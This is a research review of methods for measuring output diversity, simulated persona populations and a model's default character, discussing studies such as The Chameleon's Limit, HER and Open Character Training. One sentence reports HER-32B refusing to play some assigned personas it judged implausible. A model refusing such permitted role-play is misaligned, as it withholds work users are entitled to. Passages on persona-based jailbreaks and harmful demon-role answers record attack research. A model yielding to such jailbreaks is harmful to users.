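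Low response quality may explain the conflict. The judge gave verbalized sampling 1.17 out of 5 for quality on these tasks, compared with 3.68 for the new method. Responses that fail in different ways can share few words and lie far apart in embedding space, while a judge may still rate them as similar. The automatic metrics and the judge's ratings are also slightly mismatched, because Chen and colleagues calculated the metrics at several temperatures but used the judge only at 0.7.

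The judge is not a reliable reference either. When five model judges scored the same outputs, their agreement on diversity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.392. It was 0.586 for quality and 0.654 for novelty, meaning how far a response departs from the model's usual ones. The diversity ratings covered 95 sets of ten responses, all from one model with one sampling method. If those sets were about equally varied, the judges had few differences to detect, so agreement could be higher when comparing very different models.

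Chen and colleagues also estimated how much the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-1.7B differed between pairs of system prompts, and compared this with how much the responses differed. Across the four sets of tasks, the rank correlation was 0.56 to 0.69 for embedding distance and 0.25 to 0.71 for n-gram differences. Token probabilities therefore carried some information about differences in content. However, this measure of token probabilities compares two distributions, which can differ greatly even if both have low entropy.

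### Whether weak correlation is to be expected

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy directly with other metrics in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*. The models solved practical problems with everyday objects, developed research ideas and wrote stories. At each step, a model sampled ten continuations, and an entailment classifier grouped them by meaning. The most probable continuation became part of the solution, and the process repeated.

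The table shows the rank correlations of semantic entropy with embedding distance and with distinct-2, the share of two-token sequences that are distinct. The paper reports embedding similarity instead of distance, so the signs in the embedding columns are reversed here so that a positive value means agreement.

| Model | Problems: embedding | Problems: distinct-2 | Research: embedding | Research: distinct-2 | Stories: embedding | Stories: distinct-2 |
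|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | −0.14 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B, no reasoning | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The diversity metrics agreed moderately on research ideas but hardly at all on stories by Qwen3 with reasoning. On practical problems, Llama's semantic entropy was slightly lower when its wording was more varied.

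Tan and colleagues reply that this is expected. They argue that the other metrics mainly capture wording, while semantic entropy captures meaning and would be redundant if it correlated highly with all of them. This is reasonable for n-grams, because a model can reword one idea many times. It is less convincing for embedding distance, which researchers use because it should reflect meaning. If two measures of meaning are almost unrelated on the same stories, at least one of them is missing something important.

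The reply also makes the correlations hard to use as evidence. Elsewhere, the paper uses the negative correlation between semantic entropy and embedding similarity to support the claim that semantic entropy measures diversity. If weak correlations also count in the measure's favor, because they show that it is distinctive, then no correlation could count against it.

Weak correlations can also have more ordinary causes. The entailment classifier matched human labels on only 78% of 55 test pairs, and such errors usually weaken correlations. The score also has little room to vary, since the models' averages ranged from 1.66 to 2.19 nats and the maximum for ten samples is 2.30.

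This ceiling may also hide differences between models. On practical problems, Llama 3.1's semantic entropy was 2.13 with 8 billion parameters and 2.08 with 405 billion, equivalent to about 8.4 and 8.0 equally likely ideas. On NoveltyBench, the larger model gave 39% fewer distinct answers than the smaller one. The tasks differ, but such a gap would be hard to detect with a measure near its maximum.

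### Comparison with human judgements

Human judgements provide a better defence of semantic entropy. For 50 of the practical problems, three annotators compared solutions from three models and chose the model with the broader range of ideas. Agreement with their majority choice, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.56 for semantic entropy, 0.49 for embedding similarity and 0.34 to 0.37 for the n-gram metrics.

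Semantic entropy's advantage over embeddings is fragile. The annotators judged five complete solutions from each model, but the 0.56 agreement comes from semantic entropy along a single solution path. When Tan and colleagues averaged it over five paths, which is closer to what the annotators saw, agreement fell to 0.48. Both semantic measures still agreed with the annotators more than the n-gram metrics did.

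The study also tested entropy without grouping responses by meaning. On practical problems, its correlation with the novelty of solutions ranged from −0.12 to 0.31 across four models, compared with 0.31 to 0.47 for semantic entropy. On stories it ranged from −0.52 to 0.40, compared with 0.23 to 0.48. The signs here are also reversed from the paper's, because the paper correlates entropy with rank. The paper says humans ranked novelty in this test, but the same semantic entropy figures appear elsewhere as correlations with a model judge's rankings. In either case, entropy correlated with novelty much more consistently when responses were grouped by meaning.

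Human-written texts allow a cleaner test because the writer can control the diversity. In one dataset that Khoriaty and colleagues used, crowd workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then chose one and paraphrased it five times. An n-gram metric's correlation with whether a set contained different continuations or paraphrases was at most 0.003 in absolute value on each of three tasks, while an embedding metric's was 0.53 to 0.73. The uniformly tiny n-gram values suggest that the dataset's creators balanced it for wording. The result therefore shows that variety of wording can be unrelated to variety of content, but not how often this happens in model outputs.

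Khoriaty and colleagues also tested their own metric. A base model reads a set of answers in order, and the set scores low if the earlier answers make the last one easy to predict. The score also falls if individual answers are implausible, so that random text doesn't count as varied. The metric correlated with the human-made labels at 0.32 to 0.64, a weaker correlation than the embedding metric's on every task.

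They then applied it to OLMo-2-7B on NoveltyBench's curated prompts, after cutting the answers to each prompt to the same length. The score fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.37 after SFT, 0.31 after DPO and 0.30 after RLVR. A lexical metric and an embedding metric also showed a loss of diversity, but in Olmo 3's stories the lexical measure had risen sharply. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.6, which makes a base model less likely to repeat itself, and they compared short answers of equal length. Sampling settings and output length may therefore explain some of the disagreement between lexical and embedding metrics.

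## Simulated populations and the collapse of assigned personas

NoveltyBench compares a model's answers to the same prompt, but measuring persona range requires comparing answers across prompts that assign different personas. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao and colleagues assigned 1,144 personas to each of eight models and compared the resulting populations with real survey respondents. Which populations were most varied often depended on the measure used, including after reinforcement learning for role-play.

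### Personas and tasks

Each persona combined 26 attributes, such as age, country, occupation, social class, political ideology and hobbies. They also included a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five personality trait (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). The researchers sampled 2,000 combinations and discarded 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. They kept unusual but possible people, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant.

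Every persona completed three tasks. The first was the BFI-44, a questionnaire in which respondents rate 44 statements about their own personality from 1 to 5. The second asked which side was in the wrong in each of 131 moral dilemmas, also on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, each persona introduced itself three times in free text. Only the personality questionnaire had human answers for comparison, from 2,058 participants in the United States.

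### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

A persona's 44 answers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 44-dimensional space, so a population forms a cloud of points. Coverage is the share of human respondents who have at least one simulated persona nearby:

Cov = (1/N) Σ_j 1[d(h_j, G) ≤ r_k(h_j)].

N is the number of human respondents, h_j is the point for respondent j, and d(h_j, G) is the distance from h_j to the nearest simulated persona. The radius r_k(h_j) is the distance from h_j to its k-th nearest human neighbour. The bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

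Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, introduced coverage to evaluate generated images. They showed that even two samples from the same distribution usually score below 1, and derived the expected score from k and the sample sizes. For 2,058 people and 1,144 personas, the expected score is about 0.89 if k is 5 and 0.73 if k is 3. Xiao and colleagues don't state k, so we can't tell how far their models fell below the score expected for a perfect match.

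Coverage doesn't show how many personas are in each neighbourhood. If 900 personas gave identical answers and the other 244 were well spread, coverage could still be fairly high. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure uniformity with the Hopkins statistic. They place random probes in the region around the personas and calculate

Hopkins = Σu / (Σu + Σw),

where u is the distance from a probe to the nearest persona, and w is the distance from a sampled persona to its nearest neighbour. Randomly scattered points score about 0.5. Clusters push the score towards 1, because many probes land in the gaps, while an evenly spaced grid pushes it towards 0.

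Complexity is the local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in around a given point:

LID(x) = −[(1/(k−1)) Σ_{l<k} ln(r_l / r_k)]^−1.

Here r_l is the distance from x to its l-th nearest neighbour. Doubling the radius around x takes in about twice as many neighbours if the points lie on a line, four times as many if they lie on a flat surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. In an illustration from Xiao and colleagues, a single winding line of points passes through enough human neighbourhoods to reach a coverage of 0.89, but its local dimension is 1.

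Xiao and colleagues suggest on their project page that points along a line in a 44-dimensional space would also score well on uniformity. This depends on the line's direction. If it runs diagonally, most random probes land far from it, so the Hopkins statistic is close to 1 even when the points are evenly spaced. A high Hopkins value can therefore indicate low dimension as well as clustering.

Xiao and colleagues also calculate the effective number of answer options for each question, 1/Σp², where p is the share of personas choosing an option. This number ranges from 1, when all personas give the same answer, to 5, when all options are equally common. The table shows results for five of the models. The other three belong to a training sequence discussed below.

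| Population | Coverage | Complexity | Answer options | Hopkins | Moral dilemmas: complexity | Moral dilemmas: options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 0.69 | 41.8 | 2.99 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 0.91 | 45.3 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 0.71 | 15.1 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 0.68 | 32.3 | 2.01 |
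| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 0.50 | 42.6 | 2.86 |

Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage, but its complexity was half the human value. When the sample grew from 50 to 1,100 personas, coverage and complexity rose slowly and stayed far below the human values. More detailed personas may not help either. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* reports that richer descriptions made personas less distinct from one another.

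### Varied answers outside the human range

MiniMax's role-play model, MiniMax-M2-Her, looks very diverse if coverage is ignored. Its complexity was well above the human value, its Hopkins statistic was exactly 0.5, and it used more of the answer scale than people did. But only 6% of the human respondents had one of its personas nearby.

Random answers could produce much the same pattern. A model that chose every rating at random would use all five options equally, have high complexity, and have a Hopkins statistic near 0.5. Its coverage would be low because people answer related questions consistently and random ratings would not. For example, someone who agrees that they are talkative will usually disagree that they are quiet.

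Too much spread can lower coverage abruptly. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports a test with artificial data in which coverage stayed at 1 as the generated points spread out, then fell to 0 once they lay outside the neighbourhoods of the real points.

MiniMax-M2-Her's answers weren't completely random. The Spearman correlation between its personas' assigned trait levels and their questionnaire scores was 0.41, compared with above 0.9 for most of the other models. Its self-introductions also appear very noisy. The researchers measured features such as length, hedging and emotional words in three introductions from each persona. Only 17% of the variation in these features came from differences between personas rather than among the same persona's introductions, the lowest share of the eight models.

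Coverage, uniformity and complexity describe the pooled population, so they mix noise in each persona's answers with differences due to the assigned persona, as the pooled entropy in *RAGEN-2* does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* uses a questionnaire about moral values to measure variation across personas separately from variation within each persona. Giving each persona the BFI-44 more than once would allow the same separation here.

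*A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her* describes how MiniMax trained the model using RLHF based on user behaviour, identified "Entropy Degradation" as the primary risk and stopped training early when diversity dropped. The model came first on MiniMax's own role-play benchmark, which tests for errors in 100-turn conversations. Although MiniMax preserved diversity during training and the model played individual characters well, its answers to a questionnaire evidently didn't have a human-like range.

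### Fidelity to each persona

In models that followed their personas more closely, personas assigned high and low levels of a trait instead scored too far apart relative to the variation within each group. Xiao and colleagues define fidelity as the correlation between assigned trait levels and questionnaire scores. They measure the gap between the high and low groups with Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Every model with fidelity above 0.9 had an average d above 6. For Qwen3-32B, fidelity was 0.94 and d was 13.7.

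The researchers call this a tradeoff between fidelity and diversity. A model can reliably rank "high extraversion" personas above "low extraversion" ones by pushing the two groups to opposite ends of the scale, but this turns the personas into caricatures. For comparison, they note that groups of people usually differ on the Big Five by a d of 0.1 to 0.5, and that a d of 2 counts as "huge".

This comparison overstates the exaggeration because those human groups weren't selected for high or low levels of the trait. If we sort people by their scores on a normally distributed trait, the top and bottom thirds differ by a d of about 4.1, and the top and bottom tenths by about 8.5. Qwen3-32B's 13.7 is extreme by either standard. Qwen3-30B-A3B's 7.7 falls between the two, so whether it is extreme depends on what "high" and "low" should mean.

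A large d can also come from too little variety within each group. Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4, so a d of 13.7 requires a standard deviation within groups of at most 0.29. So Qwen3-32B's personas with the same assigned level of a trait must have scored almost alike on it, even though they differed in age, occupation, country and many other attributes. In a blog post about the study, Xiao and colleagues recommend measuring variation within groups as well as average responses.

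The fidelity score itself favours such uniformity. If the three trait levels are equally common and few scores are tied, the highest possible correlation is about 0.94. A model reaches it only when every low persona scores below every neutral one, and every neutral persona below every high one. Real people's scores would overlap, since someone described as very sociable may still rate themselves lower than someone described as average.

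However, models with higher fidelity didn't generally have lower coverage; the rank correlation between the two was about +0.46 across the eight models. Fidelity and Cohen's d rank the models in the same order apart from ties, probably because both measure how well a model separates the trait levels. The tradeoff is therefore mainly between following the labels and preserving as much overlap and individual variation as humans show.

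### Different tasks, different rankings

CoSER-Llama-8B, fine-tuned on dialogue from novels, had the least varied personality answers. It used only the ratings 1, 3 and 5, and 83.7% of its answers were 3. But on the moral dilemmas, it had the highest complexity of all eight models and used the widest range of answers. Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage on personality but the lowest complexity on the dilemmas, where all 1,144 personas gave the same answer to 17 of the 131 questions.

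Across all eight models, the rank correlation between complexity on personality and complexity on moral dilemmas is about −0.02. From a model's rank on one questionnaire, therefore, you can predict almost nothing about its persona range on the other.

High complexity on the moral dilemmas may not reflect the personas. Assigned political ideology explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variation in answers, and with four ideologies and 1,144 personas, chance alone would produce about 0.3%. Other attributes could still matter, but CoSER-Llama-8B's wide range of answers might be mostly noise. Without human answers to the dilemmas, we also can't tell whether a complexity of 45.3 is better than 15.1.

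The instructions may also have weakened the personas' influence. Each persona was prompted to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer", which could make a model less likely to draw on political or religious commitments. The personality questionnaire had no such instruction.

The self-introductions also showed narrowing in which assigned traits they mentioned. Averaged over the models, 89% of introductions mentioned the assigned gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. These figures come from keyword searches, so an introduction could suggest someone's class through their job or neighbourhood without being counted.

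Templates also reduced variety in ways that the share of unique opening sentences didn't measure. That share was similar for Llama-3.1-8B (72%) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (75%), but Llama followed a rigid outline of 11 parts, from a greeting to a closing summary of its identity, while Qwen reordered or omitted parts to suit the persona.

### Persona range after role-play training

Xiao and colleagues also examined a training sequence starting with Qwen3-32B. CoSER-Qwen-32B represents the model after SFT on role-play, and HER-32B is the model after SFT and reinforcement learning.

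| Measure | Human respondents | Qwen3-32B | CoSER-Qwen-32B | HER-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Hopkins | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 14.4 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Answer options | 3.69 | 3.23 | 2.35 | 3.58 |
| Fidelity | – | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's d | – | 13.7 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| Moral dilemmas: complexity | – | 31.7 | 28.4 | 38.5 |
| Moral dilemmas: options | – | 1.83 | 1.95 | 3.21 |

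After SFT, all four measures with a human reference moved away from the human value. They moved away much more sharply when SFT turned Llama-3.1-8B into CoSER-Llama-8B. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and the effective number of answer options fell from 3.36 to 1.36.

The measures conflict after reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues conclude that this stage added complexity but moved the population further from humans. Only coverage supports the second part of that conclusion. HER-32B was closer to the human respondents than either earlier model on the Hopkins statistic, complexity and the effective number of answer options.

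The measures can conflict because the others don't depend on which answers are common. Suppose people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5, and 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of them choose each rating, while the shares for a model's personas are 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Both populations have 3.85 effective options, but the personas disagree with the statement much more often. Even if the personas matched people's shares on every question, they could combine their answers in ways that people rarely do.

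To train the final model in *HER*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with dialogues from the CoSER dataset, which covers 17,966 characters from 771 books, according to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026). A teacher model added the characters' private thoughts and a hidden plan for each reply. They then trained Qwen3-32B on the results with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). During reinforcement learning, a judge model compared each new reply with one from the SFT model. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

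This reward applies to one reply in one scene, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to make different characters answer differently. Qwen3-32B's score on the CoSER role-play benchmark still rose from 22.9 to 50.9 after SFT and 53.1 after reinforcement learning, according to the results table in cydu24's *HER* repository. Better portrayal of individual literary characters therefore coincided with lower coverage of human personalities.

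CoSER-Qwen-32B, the intermediate model in the persona study, is an approximation that Xiao and colleagues trained themselves, not the repository's SFT model. The differences between it and HER-32B may therefore come partly from different SFT. For instance, Du and colleagues rewrote their dialogues to vary the order of thoughts, actions and speech, which increased the number of distinct patterns from 661 to 939. The approximation affects how much of the fall in coverage from 0.64 to 0.38 can be attributed to reinforcement learning, but not the size of the overall fall.

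HER-32B also refused some personas outright. It rejected one accountant partly because high neuroticism and low agreeableness seemed incompatible with a stable accounting career, and partly for the more reasonable reason that the accountant had no education.

### How far the human comparison reaches

All the human respondents lived in the United States, while the personas came from several countries. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their results conservative, because a worldwide human sample would be harder to cover. But a model that correctly gave Nigerian or Brazilian personas different answers might also lose coverage, because some of those personas could fall outside the American neighbourhoods. Sampling combinations of attributes also doesn't reproduce how common they are among real people, so even perfectly realistic personas might not match the human distribution.

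It is also unclear how stable a realistic persona should be. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) analysed three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, written in different forums. Only about 1% of the variation in personality scores was between users, compared with 80% and 91% in two simulations that gave each user a fixed persona. Errors in scoring single posts would exaggerate the variation within users, but people do behave differently in different settings. Changes between repeated answers to an identical prompt are more likely to be noise.

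All eight models had already been post-trained before the study, so the results can't show how much persona range the original post-training removed. Xiao and colleagues left out base models because they don't reliably follow instructions to play a persona. The study also didn't measure token entropy, so it can't establish whether entropy rose or fell with coverage or complexity in these models.

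Sampling settings could also explain some differences between models. The researchers generally kept each model's default settings, except for the self-introductions, which they generated at a temperature of 0.9. A higher default temperature would add noise and could raise complexity without changing the characters a model can play.

Because every prompt assigned a persona, the questionnaires measure persona range and not default character.

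## Classifiers and activation measures of a model's own character

When a model has no assigned persona, its outputs show its default character. A classifier can label each output by the character or trait it expresses, and the entropy of the labels measures how varied that default character is.

Another approach is to look for character in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. So far, researchers have mostly used both approaches to identify or change a character, not to measure variety.

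### Fixed labels and labels drawn from the data

The number of labels in a fixed list limits the entropy. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* has lists of 8, 12 and 23 author personas, with maximum entropies of 2.08, 2.48 and 3.14 nats. The shortest list leaves out "a pedant", so a classifier restricted to it might label a pedant as "someone who loves order and structure". Fixed labels make it easy to compare models, but a classifier can't use them to identify a character that nobody anticipated.

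Clustering groups the outputs by similarity, without a predefined list of characters. It can find unexpected characters, but the number of groups depends on the settings, and the groups may reflect topic or length. The groups also differ between checkpoints if researchers cluster each checkpoint separately, so it is safer to pool the outputs from before and after training, cluster them once, and calculate each checkpoint's entropy over the shared groups.

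Lu and colleagues used an intermediate method on base models. They generated hundreds of completions of openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". A language model summarized each completion in a few words. The researchers then chose eight to ten broad labels, and the language model applied them in a second pass.

### What classifier errors do to the count

Suppose a model has one character, and a ten-class classifier mislabels 10% of its outputs, spreading the errors evenly over the other nine labels. The measured entropy is

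−0.9 ln 0.9 − 9 × (0.1/9) ln(0.1/9) = 0.54 nats,

which corresponds to 1.7 apparent characters. A model that shows all ten characters equally often still gets the correct 2.30 nats, because the errors balance out. A collapse from ten characters to one would therefore look like a fall of 1.76 nats instead of 2.30.

Errors can also make two models with the same number of characters appear to differ. If a second model has one character too, but writes shorter answers that the classifier mislabels 20% of the time, it will appear to have 2.6 characters. Other errors hide variety, such as giving every unclear output the most common label.

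Researchers can estimate the classifier's error rates from a hand-labelled sample and use them to correct the measured shares. In the ten-class example, a character with a true share p gets a share q = 0.9p + (0.1/9)(1 − p) of the labels, so p = (q − 0.011)/0.889. A measured share of 0.9 then corresponds to a true share of 1. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for the hand-labelled sample and the model under study, but training can change them.

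Another check is to split long outputs in half and label the halves separately. If the model has several characters, a sarcastic first half will usually come with a sarcastic second half. If it has only one and the labeling errors are independent, the two labels will be unrelated. The outputs should all answer the same prompt, since differences in topic could also make the two labels match.

### Recognizing a trained persona

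In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned models new default characters. They described each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a remorseful one, in roughly ten first-person statements. They first used DPO to train a model to prefer the responses of a teacher model that followed the statements, a stage they called distillation. They then fine-tuned the model on 12,000 of its own reflections and conversations with itself, a stage they called introspection.

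They also trained a classifier for each model to identify which of the 11 personas a response best matched. To test how well a persona persisted, they added instructions such as "Respond naturally only" to 500 prompts and checked whether the classifier could still recognize it. Models that had a persona only from a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, worked much better for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. The fine-tuned models had the highest average scores.

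In another test, the original model wrote a first answer in its usual manner, and the trained model then replied to "Tell me more". The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect classification.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

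The higher scores show that the persona persisted and was easy to distinguish from the other ten, but they don't measure its variety. A sarcastic model that always made the same joke could score as well as one that never repeated itself. A low score isn't evidence of variety either. The classifier has no label for a plain assistant, so it must assign a plain answer to one of the 11 personas.

The variety of subjects a model writes about can also change separately from its persona. Before character training, Llama wrote very similar haiku, often about winter and moonlight. In the published example, the humorous version still wrote about snow after distillation, but after introspection it compared its thoughts to popcorn. With only one poem per stage, the example illustrates the distinction but doesn't measure it.

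Resistance to instructions can be a loss of persona range. One of the eight added instructions is to use the style of "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". A model that stays sarcastic under this instruction has a steady default character, but it has failed to produce a different one on request. Other instructions are to use whatever style "feels most like you", so sarcasm is a reasonable response to them. The average score combines both kinds, so it can't distinguish a firm default from a reduced range.

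### Which traits a model chooses

Maiya and colleagues also tested what they call revealed preferences. They used a system prompt to give the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instruct it to adopt one without saying which it chose. The model then answered an ordinary user request, and a judge model decided which trait it had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to calculate an Elo score for each trait, as in chess rankings.

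After character training, the scores were much more spread out. On the usual Elo scale, a model chooses equally between two traits with the same score, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. A gap of 400 points gives odds of ten to one and an entropy of 0.30 nats. The wider spread therefore suggests that the models' choices of trait became less varied. However, random judging would also pull the scores together, so a narrow spread could reflect an unreliable judge rather than a varied model. The judge was also the teacher model from distillation, and the researchers acknowledge a risk of circularity in using model-based classifiers.

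The three models also became more alike. The average rank correlation between their trait scores rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the "loving" persona. This is unsurprising, since they had the same teacher and the same written statements. Only a comparison between models could detect this kind of narrowing.

A strong preference after training doesn't show that training removed variety, because the model may have had an equally strong preference before. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), reinforcement learning based on a written constitution made models almost always choose certain cheeses and American companies, which the original gpt-oss-20b rarely chose. If the share of such choices rose from 5% to 95%, the entropy would be 0.20 nats both before and after, so the model's character would have changed without becoming less varied.

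### Directions for characters in activations

Lu and colleagues extracted directions for characters from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in four steps:

1. They wrote five system prompts for each of their 275 roles and collected 1,200 responses per role.
2. A judge model labelled each response as full role-play, partial role-play (the model still identified as an AI) or no role-play. They discarded the last group.
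3. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over all tokens of the remaining responses, separately for full and partial role-play. This produced between 377 and 463 vectors per model.
4. They subtracted the overall mean and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors differed most.

The leading direction separated fantastical characters, such as bards, ghosts and leviathans, from evaluators, reviewers and consultants. It ordered the roles similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from the consultant end, but well inside the range on the other leading directions. The researchers therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the default assistant's average activation minus the average for fully played roles.

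Explaining 70% of the variation between roles took 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Many distinct characters can lie along one direction, so the number of directions isn't the number of characters. Averaging also removes the variation within each role, so a model with rigid characters could have the same vectors as one whose characters vary from answer to answer.

Position on the axis doesn't identify a character either. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but in a test on Qwen, playing a demon led to more harmful answers.

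### Base models and drift

Lu and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned Gemma's role-play responses through its base version. The three leading directions were very similar in the two models, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. This suggests that the model had learned the main distinctions between characters before post-training. But both models processed the same text, so the comparison doesn't show how often the base model would produce these characters by itself.

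When they also steered base models towards the assistant end of the axis, completions of "My job is to" more often described therapists and consultants and less often a religious purpose. The assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters from pretraining.

Activations can also move without becoming less varied. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports that SFT moved behaviour-related structures in the activations further from the base model than reinforcement learning did. If training shifted every role vector by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them wouldn't change. A test of narrowing would need to measure those distances as well as the shift.

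The position of the default character also depends on the conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The embedding of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position was from the previous response's. Requests for bounded tasks and technical explanations kept models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests for a particular authorial voice moved them away.

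A study that used only coding questions could therefore find a very uniform default character and miss the variation in other conversations. Tests before and after training need the same mix of prompts, preferably including emotional and philosophical ones.

### Topic, style and missing labels

Both classifiers and activation measures may respond to topic instead of character. Asking every persona the same questions, as both main studies do, helps, but a persona can still bring up its own topics, as a mathematical persona does with mathematics. A stricter test would train the classifier on some topics and evaluate it on others. The test of added instructions in *Open Character Training* doesn't do this, because the classifier was trained on responses to the same 500 questions.

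There is also causal evidence for the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues prevented activations from moving too far from the assistant end, which reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall benchmark performance. An axis that reflected only the topic of a conversation would be unlikely to have this effect.

Style is harder to control for, because it can be part of a character. The persona definitions that judges use in *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) exclude features such as verbosity or directness as evidence of a persona. This is sensible for an "evil" or sycophantic persona. But in *Open Character Training*, the casual and poetic models both decline to say where to buy steroids, and their refusals differ mainly in style. Rewriting their answers in neutral prose would remove most of the evidence that they have different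 characters. Reporting results with and without style controls would show how much of the measured variety depends on style.

Characters outside the list are a simpler problem. Researchers can add a "none of these" label, cluster the outputs that receive it, and read a sample from each cluster. If that label becomes more common after training, a fall in entropy over the original labels may not mean that the model's range of characters has narrowed.

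### Rarely shown and unreachable characters

A model can stop showing a character by default and still be able to play it. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) has models choose between three ways of handling an emotion at work. With no persona, they chose deep acting (trying to feel the appropriate emotion) 68.0% of the time. Naming a character lowered the average to 36.6%. Measuring only the default would have missed most of this variety.

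Sampling is also a poor way to find rare characters. A character that appears in 0.1% of outputs will appear about once in 1,000 samples, and the ten-class classifier described above would mislabel about 11 other outputs as that character.

Li and colleagues define an unreachable persona more directly. Let E(c, x) be the average strength, from 0 to 1, with which a model expresses the persona when system prompt c requests it and the user asks question x. The persona is inaccessible at tolerance ε if

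E(c, x) ≤ ε

for every such prompt and every question that gives the persona an opportunity to appear. Default outputs can't establish this, because nobody has requested the persona.

The researchers could not try every prompt, so they tested each persona with 50 new questions and five new wordings of the request. When asked to be impolite, Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 3.8 out of 4 for impoliteness. An unlearning method then made the model much less likely to reproduce its earlier impolite answers, but it was still rude in other words, averaging about 3.7.

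An elicitation test also needs a check on response quality, because a model that has stopped producing usable answers can appear less impolite. This happened with two other methods, which seemed to remove much of the impoliteness but left response quality at only about 1 out of 100.

A character can be hard to elicit by prompting but still be present in the model, so a failed prompt doesn't prove that the character is gone. When Lu and colleagues asked models to be a lawyer or a debugger, the models typically took on the role but still identified as AIs. Steering their activations away from the assistant persona made them more likely to adopt the role fully, and Qwen sometimes invented a human name and years of experience.

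### Character measures alongside token entropy

No published study seems to have tracked a persona classifier or an activation measure of character alongside token entropy during reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close, reporting that first-token entropy and the diversity of both semantic and style embeddings fell during training. The fall in style diversity suggests that the model's manner became more uniform, but a style encoder may miss differences in values or self-description.

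Token entropy also depends on which character is speaking. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write text under eight personas. They then measured its token entropy as it processed each text under the same persona or a different one. Entropy was lower when the personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. The effect was much weaker in the base model. A fall in entropy measured only on assistant responses may therefore overstate the fall for other characters.

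G. and Lindsey also followed the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through post-training and compared its entropy on its own text with its entropy on text by other models. The base model showed no difference. After SFT, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended the effect to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning widened the gap modestly. Part of the fall in entropy may therefore occur because a model is more certain when it continues its own text, which doesn't necessarily mean that it has lost any characters. The study didn't count characters, so it can't show whether their variety changed at the same stages.

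*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows persona directions through 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A similar study of reinforcement learning could measure token entropy, default character and responses to persona requests, using the same prompts at each checkpoint.
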